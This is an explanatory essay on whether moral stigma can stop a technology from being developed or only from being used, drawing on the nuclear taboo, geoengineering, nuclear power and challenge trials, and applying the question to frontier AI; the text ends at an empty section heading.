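# Can a taboo stop a technology from being developed, or only from being used?

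## Taboos on using a technology and taboos on developing it

A technological taboo is a widely shared belief that a certain act involving a technology is so abhorrent that people refuse to do it and hardly discuss doing it. The best-known example is the taboo on using nuclear weapons. No state has exploded one in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and many scholars credit the taboo with part of that restraint. The taboo does not cover designing, building or keeping the weapons. Governments built tens of thousands of warheads over the same decades, and nine states have nuclear weapons today.

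Whether moral condemnation can also stop people from developing a technology is a separate question. Campaigners and governments have tried to forbid weapons and medical techniques at several stages between the laboratory and first use, sometimes before anyone had a working version. The answer now matters for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because some people want to make developing such models disreputable before one causes a catastrophe.

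### Norms, taboos, stigma and moratoria

A norm is a shared expectation about how people or states ought to behave. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), calls it "a standard of right or wrong", which makes it more than a habit. A taboo is an especially strong norm that marks an act as dangerous to the whole community. Tannenwald insists that the taboo is the belief about the act, and that non-use is the behaviour the belief helps to explain. Non-use can occur without a taboo, since states might leave their warheads unfired for reasons unrelated to right and wrong.

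Tannenwald's earlier article, *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005), explains why the norm against nuclear use is strong enough to be called a taboo. People expect awful consequences if it is broken, and its boundary is so clear that everyone can tell when someone has crossed it. Leaders themselves also spoke of a taboo from the early 1950s, often with annoyance. In October 1953, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told colleagues that they must somehow "remove the taboo" from these weapons. Tannenwald adds that the taboo is odd because it leaves states largely free to acquire nuclear weapons and to prepare openly for using them.

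Stigma is the loss of standing that attaches to an act and to those who commit it. *The potential stigmatizing effect of the Treaty* (Sauer and Reveraert, 2018) starts from the sociologist Erving Goffman's definition of stigma as "an attribute that is deeply discrediting". It then uses the sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan's account of how a group imposes stigma: the group labels a difference, ties the label to a crude, usually negative stereotype, separates "us" from "them", and treats "them" as worth less. This requires the group to have some power over the people it labels, and those people to share its idea of what is shameful, since disapproval has little effect on people who are proud of what they are condemned for.

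A moratorium is a declared halt to an activity, temporary or open-ended, that need not be legally binding. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain adopted one on nuclear tests in 1958. Governments can halt an activity they don't consider wrong, perhaps to allow time to study it, and people can condemn an activity that no government has agreed to stop.

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, gave the standard account of how a norm spreads. In the first stage, emergence, norm entrepreneurs (people or groups who campaign to create a norm) persuade some governments to adopt it. If enough states join, a cascade follows, in which other governments adopt the norm largely because they want to count as respectable. Finnemore and Sikkink thought this tipping point rarely comes before about a third of states have joined. In the last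 stage, internalization, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. It also matters which states join, because a norm cannot achieve its purpose without certain critical states, as a landmine ban needs the countries that make landmines.

The nuclear taboo grew roughly along these lines, although Tannenwald divides its history into only two periods, before and after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In 1945 the bomb carried no particular stigma, and about 86 percent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of its use on Japan. In the 1950s a worldwide protest movement, governments without nuclear weapons and the United Nations all argued that these weapons were different in kind. The US government resisted by adopting a policy of treating them like other munitions, and President Dwight Eisenhower said in 1955 that they should be used "just exactly as you would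 use a bullet". By the end of the decade he and Dulles had conceded that the public would not accept this. After 1962 the taboo became established in arms control agreements and official doctrine. The norm therefore arose against the wishes of the strongest state it bound, which is encouraging for campaigners, but it restricted only that state's use of weapons it already owned.

### The stages a norm can forbid

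A technology passes through several stages. Research finds out how something works. Development turns that knowledge into a working technology, up to but not including its use. Testing shows whether the technology works, production makes it in quantity, transfer passes it to others, and use applies it to its purpose. The stages overlap, and testing is part of development, though a part that outsiders often notice.

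A norm can apply to any of these stages because a norm is a belief about conduct, and each stage consists of things people do. It can also apply to some actors and not others. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons but lets five (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) keep theirs until complete disarmament.

In practice the late stages are easier to forbid, because a test explosion, a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or the fielding of a new weapon either has happened or has not. American arms control officials understood the value of such a clear line in the 1960s. The US Atomic Energy Commission wanted an exemption for "peaceful nuclear explosions", meant for industrial purposes, but the government's arms control agency wanted a rule covering every nuclear explosion. The United States gave up the peaceful programme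 in 1974, partly because of doubts about its feasibility and environmental effects. Thomas Schelling, an economist and theorist of nuclear strategy, thought the decisive argument was that peaceful blasts would get the world used to nuclear explosions.

It is hard to draw a clear line between acceptable and forbidden laboratory work. Much of it is dual-use, meaning that it has both accepted and objectionable uses. Reactors and bombs, for example, rely on the same physics. The difference lies in intent, which is hard to inspect, and a few people can do the work in secret. Nuclear tests, by contrast, had detectable effects far from the test site. By July 1953, strontium-90, a radioactive substance in fallout that can cause cancer, had turned up in animal bones and milk products. Fear of fallout led to the largest protests of that decade because it gave people who would never see a warhead a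 personal reason to object to nuclear weapons.

A taboo on a late, public act is easy to police, but a single breach may do it more harm. Tannenwald points out that someone can break the taboo on child abuse in secret and leave the taboo intact, whereas a nuclear attack would take place in front of a small society of states with few means of containing the damage to the norm. A taboo on testing also applies late, because the testers have done most of the development by the time anyone can see a test.

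### The nuclear taboo and the growth of arsenals

Tannenwald observes that nuclear arsenals grew larger and deadlier even as opinion moved towards treating any use of nuclear weapons as unacceptable, which she calls an apparent anomaly. At the height of the arms race in the 1980s, the world held nearly 70,000 of these weapons. President Harry Truman kept the bomb out of military hands because he did not regard it as an ordinary weapon, but he also began the enormous American build-up.

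On the simpler reading, a taboo on use does not affect development. American leaders came to believe they should not fire nuclear weapons but kept making them, because they thought owning them was enough to deter attack.

A more troubling reading is that the taboo on using nuclear weapons made possessing them easier to defend. Tannenwald argues that the taboo helped to stabilize deterrence between the superpowers by surrounding it with shared practices and expectations, and that governments wrote it into agreements once they accepted that nuclear weapons were for deterrence and not for use. One might infer from this, though she does not claim it, that people find a weapon more tolerable if its owner promises not to use it first. India offers some support. Its leaders had denounced nuclear weapons as immoral for years. After testing them in May 1998, they announced a policy of no first use,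 and India's draft doctrine, in justifying the new arsenal, criticized the major powers for refusing to make the same promise. India also had security reasons to test, however, so the case shows that a government can use respect for the taboo to justify owning the bomb, but not that the taboo led it to build one.

Some evidence suggests that a taboo on using a weapon can also hinder its development. In 1977 and 1978 the public protested American plans for the neutron bomb, a small warhead that releases more radiation and less blast than others. Critics feared that it would make nuclear weapons look usable, and President Jimmy Carter shelved it. Tannenwald thinks the episode can't be explained without the taboo, since the new warhead was hardly more inhumane than those already in the arsenal. The outcry seems to have affected production of this warhead, but not of large ones, because it threatened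 the line between nuclear and conventional war, whereas nobody expected large warheads to be fired lightly. The effect was brief, because Ronald Reagan ordered neutron warheads into production in 1981. Tannenwald also notes that Sweden and Switzerland once assumed they would acquire nuclear weapons and that nobody there thinks so now. This much larger change suggests that a weapon few can imagine using loses some of its appeal to states that do not yet have it.

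### The attempt to stigmatize possession

On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, which was meant to ban possession as well as use. Article 1 forbids members to develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, transfer, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Although the drafters wanted a complete ban, the list starts at development and omits research, and the preamble protects research and production for peaceful nuclear energy.

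The treaty's supporters did not expect it to disarm anyone directly. Sauer and Reveraert write that it was meant to stigmatize possession and so start a debate inside democracies that have nuclear weapons or are allied with states that do. They acknowledge that this is difficult because the governments involved regard their arsenals as a mark of superiority. Boris Johnson, then mayor of London, wrote in 2015 that without its nuclear missiles Britain would become "a kind of military capon". The Non-Proliferation Treaty adds to the difficulty because it treats five owners as legitimate for the time being, and those five are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council.

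The nuclear-armed states stayed away from the negotiations. *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, a reference page from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, records the opponents' complaint that the treaty is divisive and could undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty still came into force in January 2021, and membership has grown slowly since. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) put the number of states that had joined or were joining at 101 on 1 December 2026. That is about half the world's states and well past Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third threshold, but it includes none of the critical states, which are the nine nuclear-armed states and the allies under American nuclear protection.

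The treaty's members ended their first review conference on 4 December 2026 with a declaration attacking the "fallacy" of nuclear deterrence (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). They also agreed on an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but they put off creating a trust fund to pay for it (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026).

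Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026), however, estimates that the number of warheads available for military use rose from a low of 9,272 in 2017, the year the ban treaty was adopted, to 9,745 by early 2026. The total, including retired warheads, fell slightly to 12,187 because Russia and the United States dismantled old stock. Norwegian People's Aid favours the ban, so it has no motive to understate its effects. Its findings for 2025 also fit the pattern of stronger restraint at late stages than at early ones. No state carried out a test explosion, but all nine nuclear-armed states acted against the prohibition on developing or acquiring the weapons. The restraint on testing owes little to the new treaty, since the earlier Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had already entrenched that norm.

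The condemnation of possession has not gained acceptance under the older Non-Proliferation Treaty either. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the treaty's review conference ended in May 2026 without agreement. According to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, negotiators had already removed or weakened draft language criticizing the modernization of arsenals, along with a reminder that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. None of this proves that the stigma will never work, since supporters always expected it to act slowly and nobody knows how large the arsenals would be without it.

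### Three disputed questions

The nuclear taboo does not forbid developing nuclear weapons, and the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons bans their use and transfer but does not mention development. People who doubt that stigma can stop a technology take such cases as evidence that norms constrain only its use. Others reply that a weapon nobody may use is hardly worth building, so a ban on use can also stop development. That argument is harder to apply to nuclear weapons because they serve their owners without being fired.

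Even where a norm forbade development and nobody went ahead, it remains unclear whether stigma caused the restraint. The low-demand explanation is that few people wanted the technology in the first place. Scholars also disagree about whether stigma explains the non-use of nuclear weapons, which the political scientist Scott Sagan attributes mainly to prudence and the fear of setting a precedent. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) reviews the survey experiments on the subject. An early one found that norms only weakly constrained the American public, and a later rerun found that norms against targeting civilians constrained it significantly. Historians can study non-use through the minutes of meetings in which leaders considered using the bomb and decided against it, but a technology that nobody tried to build may leave no such record.

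The nuclear taboo is poor evidence that stigma can arise before a technology causes harm. In June 1945, before Hiroshima, some atomic scientists hoped that public opinion would come to reject the bomb as it had rejected poison gas, but they failed to prevent its use. The movement that created the taboo grew up in the following decade, when it could point to two ruined cities and drifting fallout. In August 1948 diplomats on a UN commission did try to condemn weapons in advance, by defining "weapons of mass destruction" to include any future weapon as destructive as the atomic bomb. But they were extending to unbuilt weapons a horror that people had learned from existing ones.

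## The case that stigma can keep a technology from being built

People who believe that stigma can stop development usually begin by disputing that somebody will always build a useful technology. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that the world pursues few of the technologies it could, and has slowed many valuable ones out of concern about safety or ethics. Her examples include fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning and gene drives (engineered genes that spread through a wild population). The US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year. Early researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, organized a moratorium on their own work and then wrote rules that prohibited certain experiments.

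Grace also thinks the commercial incentive to develop a new technology is weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans a year at the time. If penicillin went undeveloped for eleven years with nobody opposing it, fairly mild disapproval might delay a less useful technology for much longer.

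The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Close the Gates* (2024), lists human cloning, the engineering of heritable human genes, eugenics and advanced biological weapons as technologies that humanity chose not to develop or stopped advancing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a halt to work on superintelligence (AI that outperforms all humans at most or all cognitive tasks). In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that humanity regulates too much. They cite the licensing of hair stylists in every American state and the onerous rules that, in their view, essentially destroyed the country's nuclear power industry. They conclude that people could stop superintelligence and have not done so because they do not understand the threat.

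These lists mix different kinds of restraint. Licensing slows hairdressing without stopping it, and drug regulators worry about side effects but don't think making drugs is shameful. Governments practised eugenics on a large scale before they gave it up. The examples are good evidence that societies can hold back profitable activities, but weaker evidence that stigma was the reason. To show that it was, one needs to explain how condemnation would affect work in a laboratory.

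### How stigma could starve a field

Stigma first affects researchers' career choices. Grace expects broad condemnation of AI progress to filter into job choices, laboratory policies and national laws. Able researchers usually have other options, and even those who see nothing wrong with a field may prefer one they do not have to defend to their friends. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on the same reasoning. It predicts that putting dangerous research outside accepted social norms would have a large effect, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep a job.

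In May 2023, an evolutionary psychologist predicted a moral backlash against AI and argued that stigma can cut off the talent, money, suppliers and legal permission a field needs. In this account, researchers leave once their work embarrasses their families. Investors who already avoid tobacco and weapons avoid the field too, and because disgust spreads by association, a large company comes under pressure to sell even a small tainted subsidiary. Banks, law firms and cloud providers turn the business away. Legislators find it easy to ban what voters already consider evil, and citizens report violators, so enforcement doesn't require mass surveillance.

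The psychologist also addresses the obvious counterexample of research on intelligence and behaviour genetics, which has continued through decades of hostility. The psychologist argues that it has done so only because those fields have come to consist of people who can tolerate the hostility. AI researchers are used to prestige and could move to other well-paid computing work. However, nobody has measured whether stigma drives researchers out in this way. Outside disapproval may just draw AI researchers together if their colleagues, investors and friends all admire their work.

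Grace thinks social norms could draw people away from AI research without anyone organizing a withdrawal, including many who don't worry about AI. Hardly anyone wears Victorian dress in the street, even people who find it handsome, because it is not done. Norms about acceptable speech can survive even if few people believe in them, because those who fail to condemn a violator risk being condemned themselves. She adds that countries with quite different cultures have become similarly cautious about many of the technologies on her list, and that nearly all of them avoid human cloning without any explicit agreement to do so.

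A rival may still go ahead anyway, a problem Grace examines with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten. Each player then does better by building, whatever the other does, as in the usual picture of an arms race. Grace next supposes that any building carries some chance, p, of destroying everything both players own. A player who builds alone can now expect to gain 9 − 20p units, compared with zero if both abstain, so building alone is worthwhile only while p is below 45 percent. If the other player is building, joining in is worthwhile until p reaches 90 percent. Between those values each player does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint is stable if both expect it. The game does not include stigma, but stigma would act as an extra cost of building. A stigma worth five units would lower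 the first threshold from 45 to 20 percent. Grace says that the payoffs are made up, and the result depends on the players agreeing about the danger, which rivals may not do.

The last part of the mechanism is cost, which matters most where a norm covers only use. Unit cost usually falls by a roughly constant fraction each time total output doubles, because manufacturers learn by making things. If the fraction is a fifth, cost drops to about a tenth of its starting level after ten doublings, but only to 64 percent after two. A norm that stops buyers early therefore leaves the technology expensive and unproven, which gives the next buyer a practical reason to refuse. Rick Korzekwa of the research group AI Impacts draws this lesson from the group's case studies in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023). The studies, by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger, cover cases where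 someone might have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, most often by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere. No country has tried it, although Heninger's study in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Indirect costs, such as weaker solar power and perhaps lower crop yields, might add up to $100 billion a year.

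Solar geoengineering is the clearest of the three cases of restraint on research. Scientists proposed it in the 1970s, but until 2006 a taboo discouraged them from publishing on it, and only one or two papers appeared each year. That year Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 the annual number had passed 50. The jump suggests that the taboo, rather than a lack of interest, had kept the number low. Alarm about climate change was also growing in those years, so the end of the taboo may not explain the whole increase.

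Opposition then moved on to testing. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, and government funders, who seem to take their advice, rarely pay for research on it. Environmental groups, working with indigenous groups where they can, persuade advisory committees and governments to refuse particular experiments. Scientists tried twice to test stratospheric spraying outdoors between 2010 and 2023, when Heninger was writing, and neither test went ahead. Large countries will not use a technique whose risks nobody has measured, and opponents cite those same risks as a reason to block the experiments that would measure them.

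The taboo on publishing was also fragile, since one respected scientist was able to break it. The remaining resistance may be weakening too. Lazard, Bissett and Dyke (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, report that interest in geoengineering is rising as temperatures pass the 1.5°C threshold, although they think the methods create new ecological and security threats.

### Nuclear power

Opposition to nuclear power mainly affected deployment, and its effect varied by country. France gets 70 percent of its electricity from reactors. Italy voted against them in a 1987 referendum after the Chernobyl disaster, closed its four plants by 1990 and rejected new ones in 2011 with 94 percent of the vote. Germany decided to phase out nuclear power completely after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and shut its last reactors in April 2023.

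The German figures are the best supported, because Germans debated the policy at length and economists studied it. In the nuclear part of AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation*, Heninger cites estimates that closing half of the country's reactors cost $1.6 billion a year in operating expenses and $1.8 billion a year in climate damage, and that air pollution from the replacement plants caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. In return, Germany avoided nuclear waste and accident risk worth about $0.2 billion a year.

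The United States never banned nuclear power. From the early 1960s, local protests stopped individual plants, and the regulator kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Of the reactors begun after 1978, the first to be completed were two units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where work started in 2013. Korzekwa argues that this also held back development. Early American reactors had been getting cheaper with each doubling of capacity, and the fall in orders ended the learning and the small-scale experiments with new designs.

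Heninger estimates that the United States could save $16 billion a year by moving a fifth of its electricity from coal to nuclear power. Replacing coal would also prevent tens of thousands of premature deaths each year, and replacing gas would prevent thousands. The financial saving is uncertain because it assumes that a different regulatory regime could make American reactors much cheaper. Even if reactors became much cheaper, Heninger finds almost no direct saving from replacing natural gas, which has become cheap in the United States. A utility may therefore have chosen gas because of its cost rather than any stigma against nuclear power. Heninger is also unsure whether activists set out to make reactors unaffordable or whether the regulator had no reason to care if anyone built them.

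Demand from AI companies is now testing whether the restraint will last. In *Fission for Algorithms*, Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf (2025) argue that the push to power data centres is undermining nuclear safety regulation. They write that technology companies hope to get five to fifty gigawatts of extra nuclear power by 2028. A customer with enough money and urgency can evidently reopen a question that public opinion seemed to have settled.

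### Human challenge trials

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine or drug protects them, instead of waiting for people to catch the disease. No one ran such a trial for COVID-19 until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. AI Impacts, in *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, estimates that this delay led to the loss of $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a separate estimate that early challenge trials would have sped up licensing by one to eight months and saved 720,000 to 5.8 million years of life.

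AI Impacts attributes the restraint to ethical concern and to review boards, the committees that approve research on people, which the United States established by law in 1974. Board members are blamed if they approve a trial that goes wrong, get little credit for one that goes well, and aren't held responsible for deaths caused by delay. Opponents of challenge trials still cite the Tuskegee study, in which American government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Korzekwa thinks a company that infected volunteers against the rules would have lost its standing in medicine, a worse penalty than a fine.

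The norm held back the use of a research method here, which delayed the testing of vaccines that companies were developing very quickly anyway. The method is not taboo either. Korzekwa himself counts at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018, and Asimov Press' *Deliberate Dysentery* describes them as standard practice for testing vaccines against malaria, yellow fever and dengue. Challenge trials remain unusual, at about 30 new studies a year or 2 percent of the infectious-disease total, according to an industry estimate in PharmaVoice. Volunteers can be proud of taking part. Josh Morrison, who founded a group that campaigns for such trials, wrote about joining one in *Why I Chose to Get E. Coli* (2025). Regulators' caution during the pandemic explains more of this case than stigma does.

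### Who could have captured the value

Korzekwa thinks the biggest reason to doubt all three studies is that a technology can be worth trillions to the world but very little to anyone in a position to build it. He writes that it is unclear "whether the temptation was closer to $10B or $1T."

The gain to any one actor can be much smaller than the total benefit, as with geoengineering. Heninger estimates that a large country would gain on the order of $10 billion a year from it. A coastal city could build dikes for the same money or less, and oil companies would roughly break even. The benefits of replacing coal with reactors come largely as cleaner air, for which nobody pays the utility. Korzekwa doubts that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by selling their vaccines two months earlier, since demand was not going away. But he also notes that drug companies spend billions of dollars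 a year on trials, and that governments pay for public health and clean energy because private firms cannot profit from them, so some powerful actors had reason to want these technologies.

Critics have used the same point against applying the cases to AI. In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger used nuclear power as a precedent for a long halt to AI development. A reader replied in the comments that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and might break even a few years later, whereas a reactor pays back slowly, so regulation of AI would find less political support. Garrison Lovely, restating Grace's side of the argument in Obsolete's *Human Level AI Is Not Inevitable* (2025), acknowledges that the most common reply to calls for restraint is that the technology is "just too useful not to build."

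### Restraint that nobody remembers

If restraint is as ordinary as Grace believes, *Paths Untaken*, by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2022), offers an explanation for why so many people think it impossible. New weapons and failed arms control agreements stay in public memory, while a machine that nobody built gets little mention, if any. People who judge from the history they remember will therefore underestimate how often restraint has occurred.

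Maas's survey covers many abandoned projects. States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust over enemy territory. Edward Teller's plans for a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, never got past the design stage. Treaties ended the Vietnam-era weather modification programmes. Most of these projects ended before anyone had a working device, so they are cases of halted development. The nuclear programmes stopped at various points, some as mere proposals, while weather modification was already in use.

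One objection is that many of these ideas were simply bad. An aircraft with a reactor on board is heavy, expensive and dangerous if it crashes. Maas attributes the early decline of the electric car partly to drivers who thought petrol engines were more masculine, but batteries at the time were very poor. Several of his cases also involve a single country, and a delay in India's bomb programme did not slow nuclear weapons development anywhere else.

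Maas accepts part of this. In some cases, he writes, decision-makers thought the technology was unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and in others they dropped it because of political instability or bureaucratic quarrels. But he argues that hindsight exaggerates the role of feasibility. When a government gives up a project because of its risks or its immorality, later observers tend to assume that the project could never have worked and that the government would otherwise have pursued it. He finds real concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure "in a few cases".

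That is strong evidence against the view that technical failure explains every unbuilt machine. It is weaker evidence that stigma prevents development, because moral concern accounts for only a few cases and Maas does not separate it from fear of the consequences or respect for treaties. The missing records do not support either side, since many forgotten projects may have been abandoned for ordinary, unrecorded reasons. Maas's broader conclusion, that people choose which technologies to pursue, is easier to defend, and his later book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025) applies it to AI.

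Researchers have begun to collect the kind of evidence Maas found lacking. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) uses a public database of AI incidents and a survey of practitioners to find out why organizations abandon AI systems or never build them. Ethical concerns are among the causes, along with various other factors. According to the paper, earlier work concentrated on systems withdrawn after release because of actual or potential harm, and paid much less attention to what discourages development.

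## The case that stigma gives way when a technology is valuable

Sceptics can accept most of the cases that Grace, Korzekwa and Maas collected and still argue that restraint lasts only until somebody powerful wants the technology badly enough. They also argue that people credit stigma with stopping technologies that few wanted anyway.

The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the atomic bomb, made an early version of the argument in a 1955 article quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). He thought the branches of science and technology were so intertwined that in the long run only "a total elimination of all technological progress" could hold one of them back. Attempts to keep secret military science separate lasted perhaps five years, he wrote, and any division between useful and harmful subjects would probably break down within ten.

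Von Neumann was largely right about knowledge. In *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter on steering the order in which technologies arrive, Anders Sandberg notes that governments could not keep the general principles of nuclear weapons secret. They could restrict the materials, processes and key components, because building a bomb is a hard engineering problem. But ten years was too pessimistic in at least one field, since the taboo on publishing about geoengineering lasted for decades while the rest of atmospheric science advanced.

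### The technology completion conjecture

The best-known statement of this idea is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His technological completion conjecture is that humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. He argues that neglecting a capability only delays it, because people may reach it by an indirect route, or general advances in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

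Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be so difficult that even unlimited effort would not achieve it, or people might be able to develop a capability but never do so, even though science continues. A stigma that permanently prevented a technology would be an example of the second.

The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, a reference page on a discussion site for effective altruists, gives a stronger version of the idea. It drops the words "important basic" and extends the claim to every capability that physics allows. Sandberg points out that this can't be strictly true. Civilization has finite time and resources, and the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build.

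The conjecture therefore depends heavily on what counts as "important". It concerns capabilities, so an abandoned machine is not a counterexample if another machine does the same job. Nobody built Teller's ten-gigaton bomb, but states gained the power to destroy any city with smaller bombs. This somewhat weakens Maas's list of abandoned projects as evidence against the conjecture. But if a capability counts as important only when somebody badly wants it, the conjecture comes close to the truism that people get what they badly want and keep trying for.

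The word "eventually" is also loose, because it sets no date. Sandberg's illustrations involve long waits. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew a few centuries before the helicopter. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers finished most of it in 1991, although Babbage's contemporaries could probably have made the parts precisely enough. A technology can be delayed for a long time and still be almost certain to be built. Suppose ten laboratories could build a condemned technology, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so in any year. The chance that all ten abstain is about a half over 70 years and about one in a thousand over 700 years.

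Sandberg also offers a weaker reading, which requires only that an advanced civilization could achieve a missing capability if it needed or wanted to. A society that could build something but always declined to would satisfy that version. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability does not imply using it. The conjecture is therefore compatible with a permanent taboo on use and with centuries of restraint in development, which may be all that campaigners want, and it gives little reason to expect a particular ban to fail soon. It is also nearly impossible to refute, since any unbuilt technology might still be built later.

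### Rivals who abstain

Competition is a better reason. Allan Dafoe set out the argument from competition in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, when he was directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. He wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by a logic of its own and shapes society more than people shape it. An old objection to determinism is that technology only opens a door and forces nobody through it. Dafoe answered that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through."

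According to this argument, a community can follow its own ideas about which technologies to use, but it must compete with its neighbours for the resources that sustain its way of life. It also faces the possibility of war, though perhaps not for generations. If one group adopts a technology that gives it an advantage, the others have to adopt it too or lose ground. Few groups have to be defeated for this to happen, because governments anticipate the danger and adopt early. Dafoe thinks this is why historians who study single decisions tend to see free choice, while people who study centuries see a trend. Stigma, on this view, is one of a community's own ideas about technology, and it lasts as long as abstaining puts the community at little disadvantage.

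Dafoe's main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for more than 250 years from 1603, gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them whether or not they made guns, and the samurai returned to the sword. Dafoe says Japan lost the technology. But according to Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), the government never outlawed guns and kept ordering 250 to 300 small ones every other year. A century of such orders would have armed at most 3 percent of half a million samurai. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy entered Tokyo Bay with 64-pound guns, while the cannon on shore were over 200 years old and fired shot of six to eight pounds. The shogunate fell in 1867, and by the end of the century Japan had modernized and become a great military power.

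Samurai culture made guns unattractive, but Scharre and Lamberth think the decisive factor was that Japan had nobody to fight. In England, Henry VIII forbade guns in 1523 to anyone earning less than £100 a year, but in 1543, when he was at war with France, he authorized them for every male aged 16 or over. Medieval popes condemned the crossbow in 1097 and again in 1139 for use against Christians, but armies were using it widely by the end of the twelfth century.

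Japan is good evidence that a rival can end a society's restraint, but not that restraint is futile, since Japan's lasted longer than most states. It is also hard to attribute that restraint to stigma alone, because a government that monopolized gun orders and faced no enemy would have let gunmaking decline whatever the samurai felt about it.

It is uncertain how strong this pressure is today. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that leaders do more to speed the adoption of new technology when competition among states is stronger, because they fear attack or coercion. But they study technology in general, and a government building railways, for example, has no moral objection to overcome. Dafoe concedes that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era and that the world has much more culture in common than it did a century ago. He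 still thinks that a warning about losing ground to an adversary can move almost any government to act.

The argument also applies only where the adopter gains at the expense of those who abstain. A country that ran human challenge trials in 2020, for example, would have had vaccines a little earlier, but its neighbours would have lost nothing. Where a rival can adopt the technology too, the advantage may disappear as soon as both sides have it.

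### When bans hold

Sandberg looked at many kinds of bans and restrictions to see which held. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely at the urging of the dairy industry. The US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s and failed, because anyone can copy and carry code. Recreational drugs are still widely produced and used after decades of effort against them. The successes he counts include the music industry's campaign to keep high-fidelity digital tape recorders from consumers and the 1977 convention against weather modification in war, a technique that was already unreliable.

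Sandberg thinks a ban can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, or when its use is obvious. It can also work when few people or none want the technology, and when one authority decides on the ban and enforces it. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology in small, cheap places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives are strong, and when there are many regulators, developers or customers. The example of the ten laboratories shows why the number of developers matters. If a thousand laboratories could do the work, each as law-abiding as those ten, someone would more likely than not break the ban within the first year.

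Sandberg observes that bans affect research and commerce more than the technology itself. Researchers mostly work in the open, for organisations that want to obey the law and win grants and prestige, while criminals have already accepted the risk of punishment. Drug prohibition drastically reduced scientific study of the banned substances, but illegal producers still devised new ways of making fentanyl and new drugs that the law did not yet cover. So the drug laws hindered open research more than use, the reverse of the nuclear taboo. Condemnation should be most effective against technologies that only open, well-funded institutions can develop, and least effective against those that a competent chemist can make in a makeshift lab.

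Sandberg concludes that none of the bans were completely effective. He expects that somebody will sooner or later develop "lightweight" deadly technologies even if they are illegal, because any large population contains outliers. However, he drew the conditions from patterns in a set of examples and did not test them on new ones. Most of the examples are also laws, some of which existed to protect an industry, and they did not always involve stigma, since people could eat margarine without losing social standing.

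### The low-demand explanation

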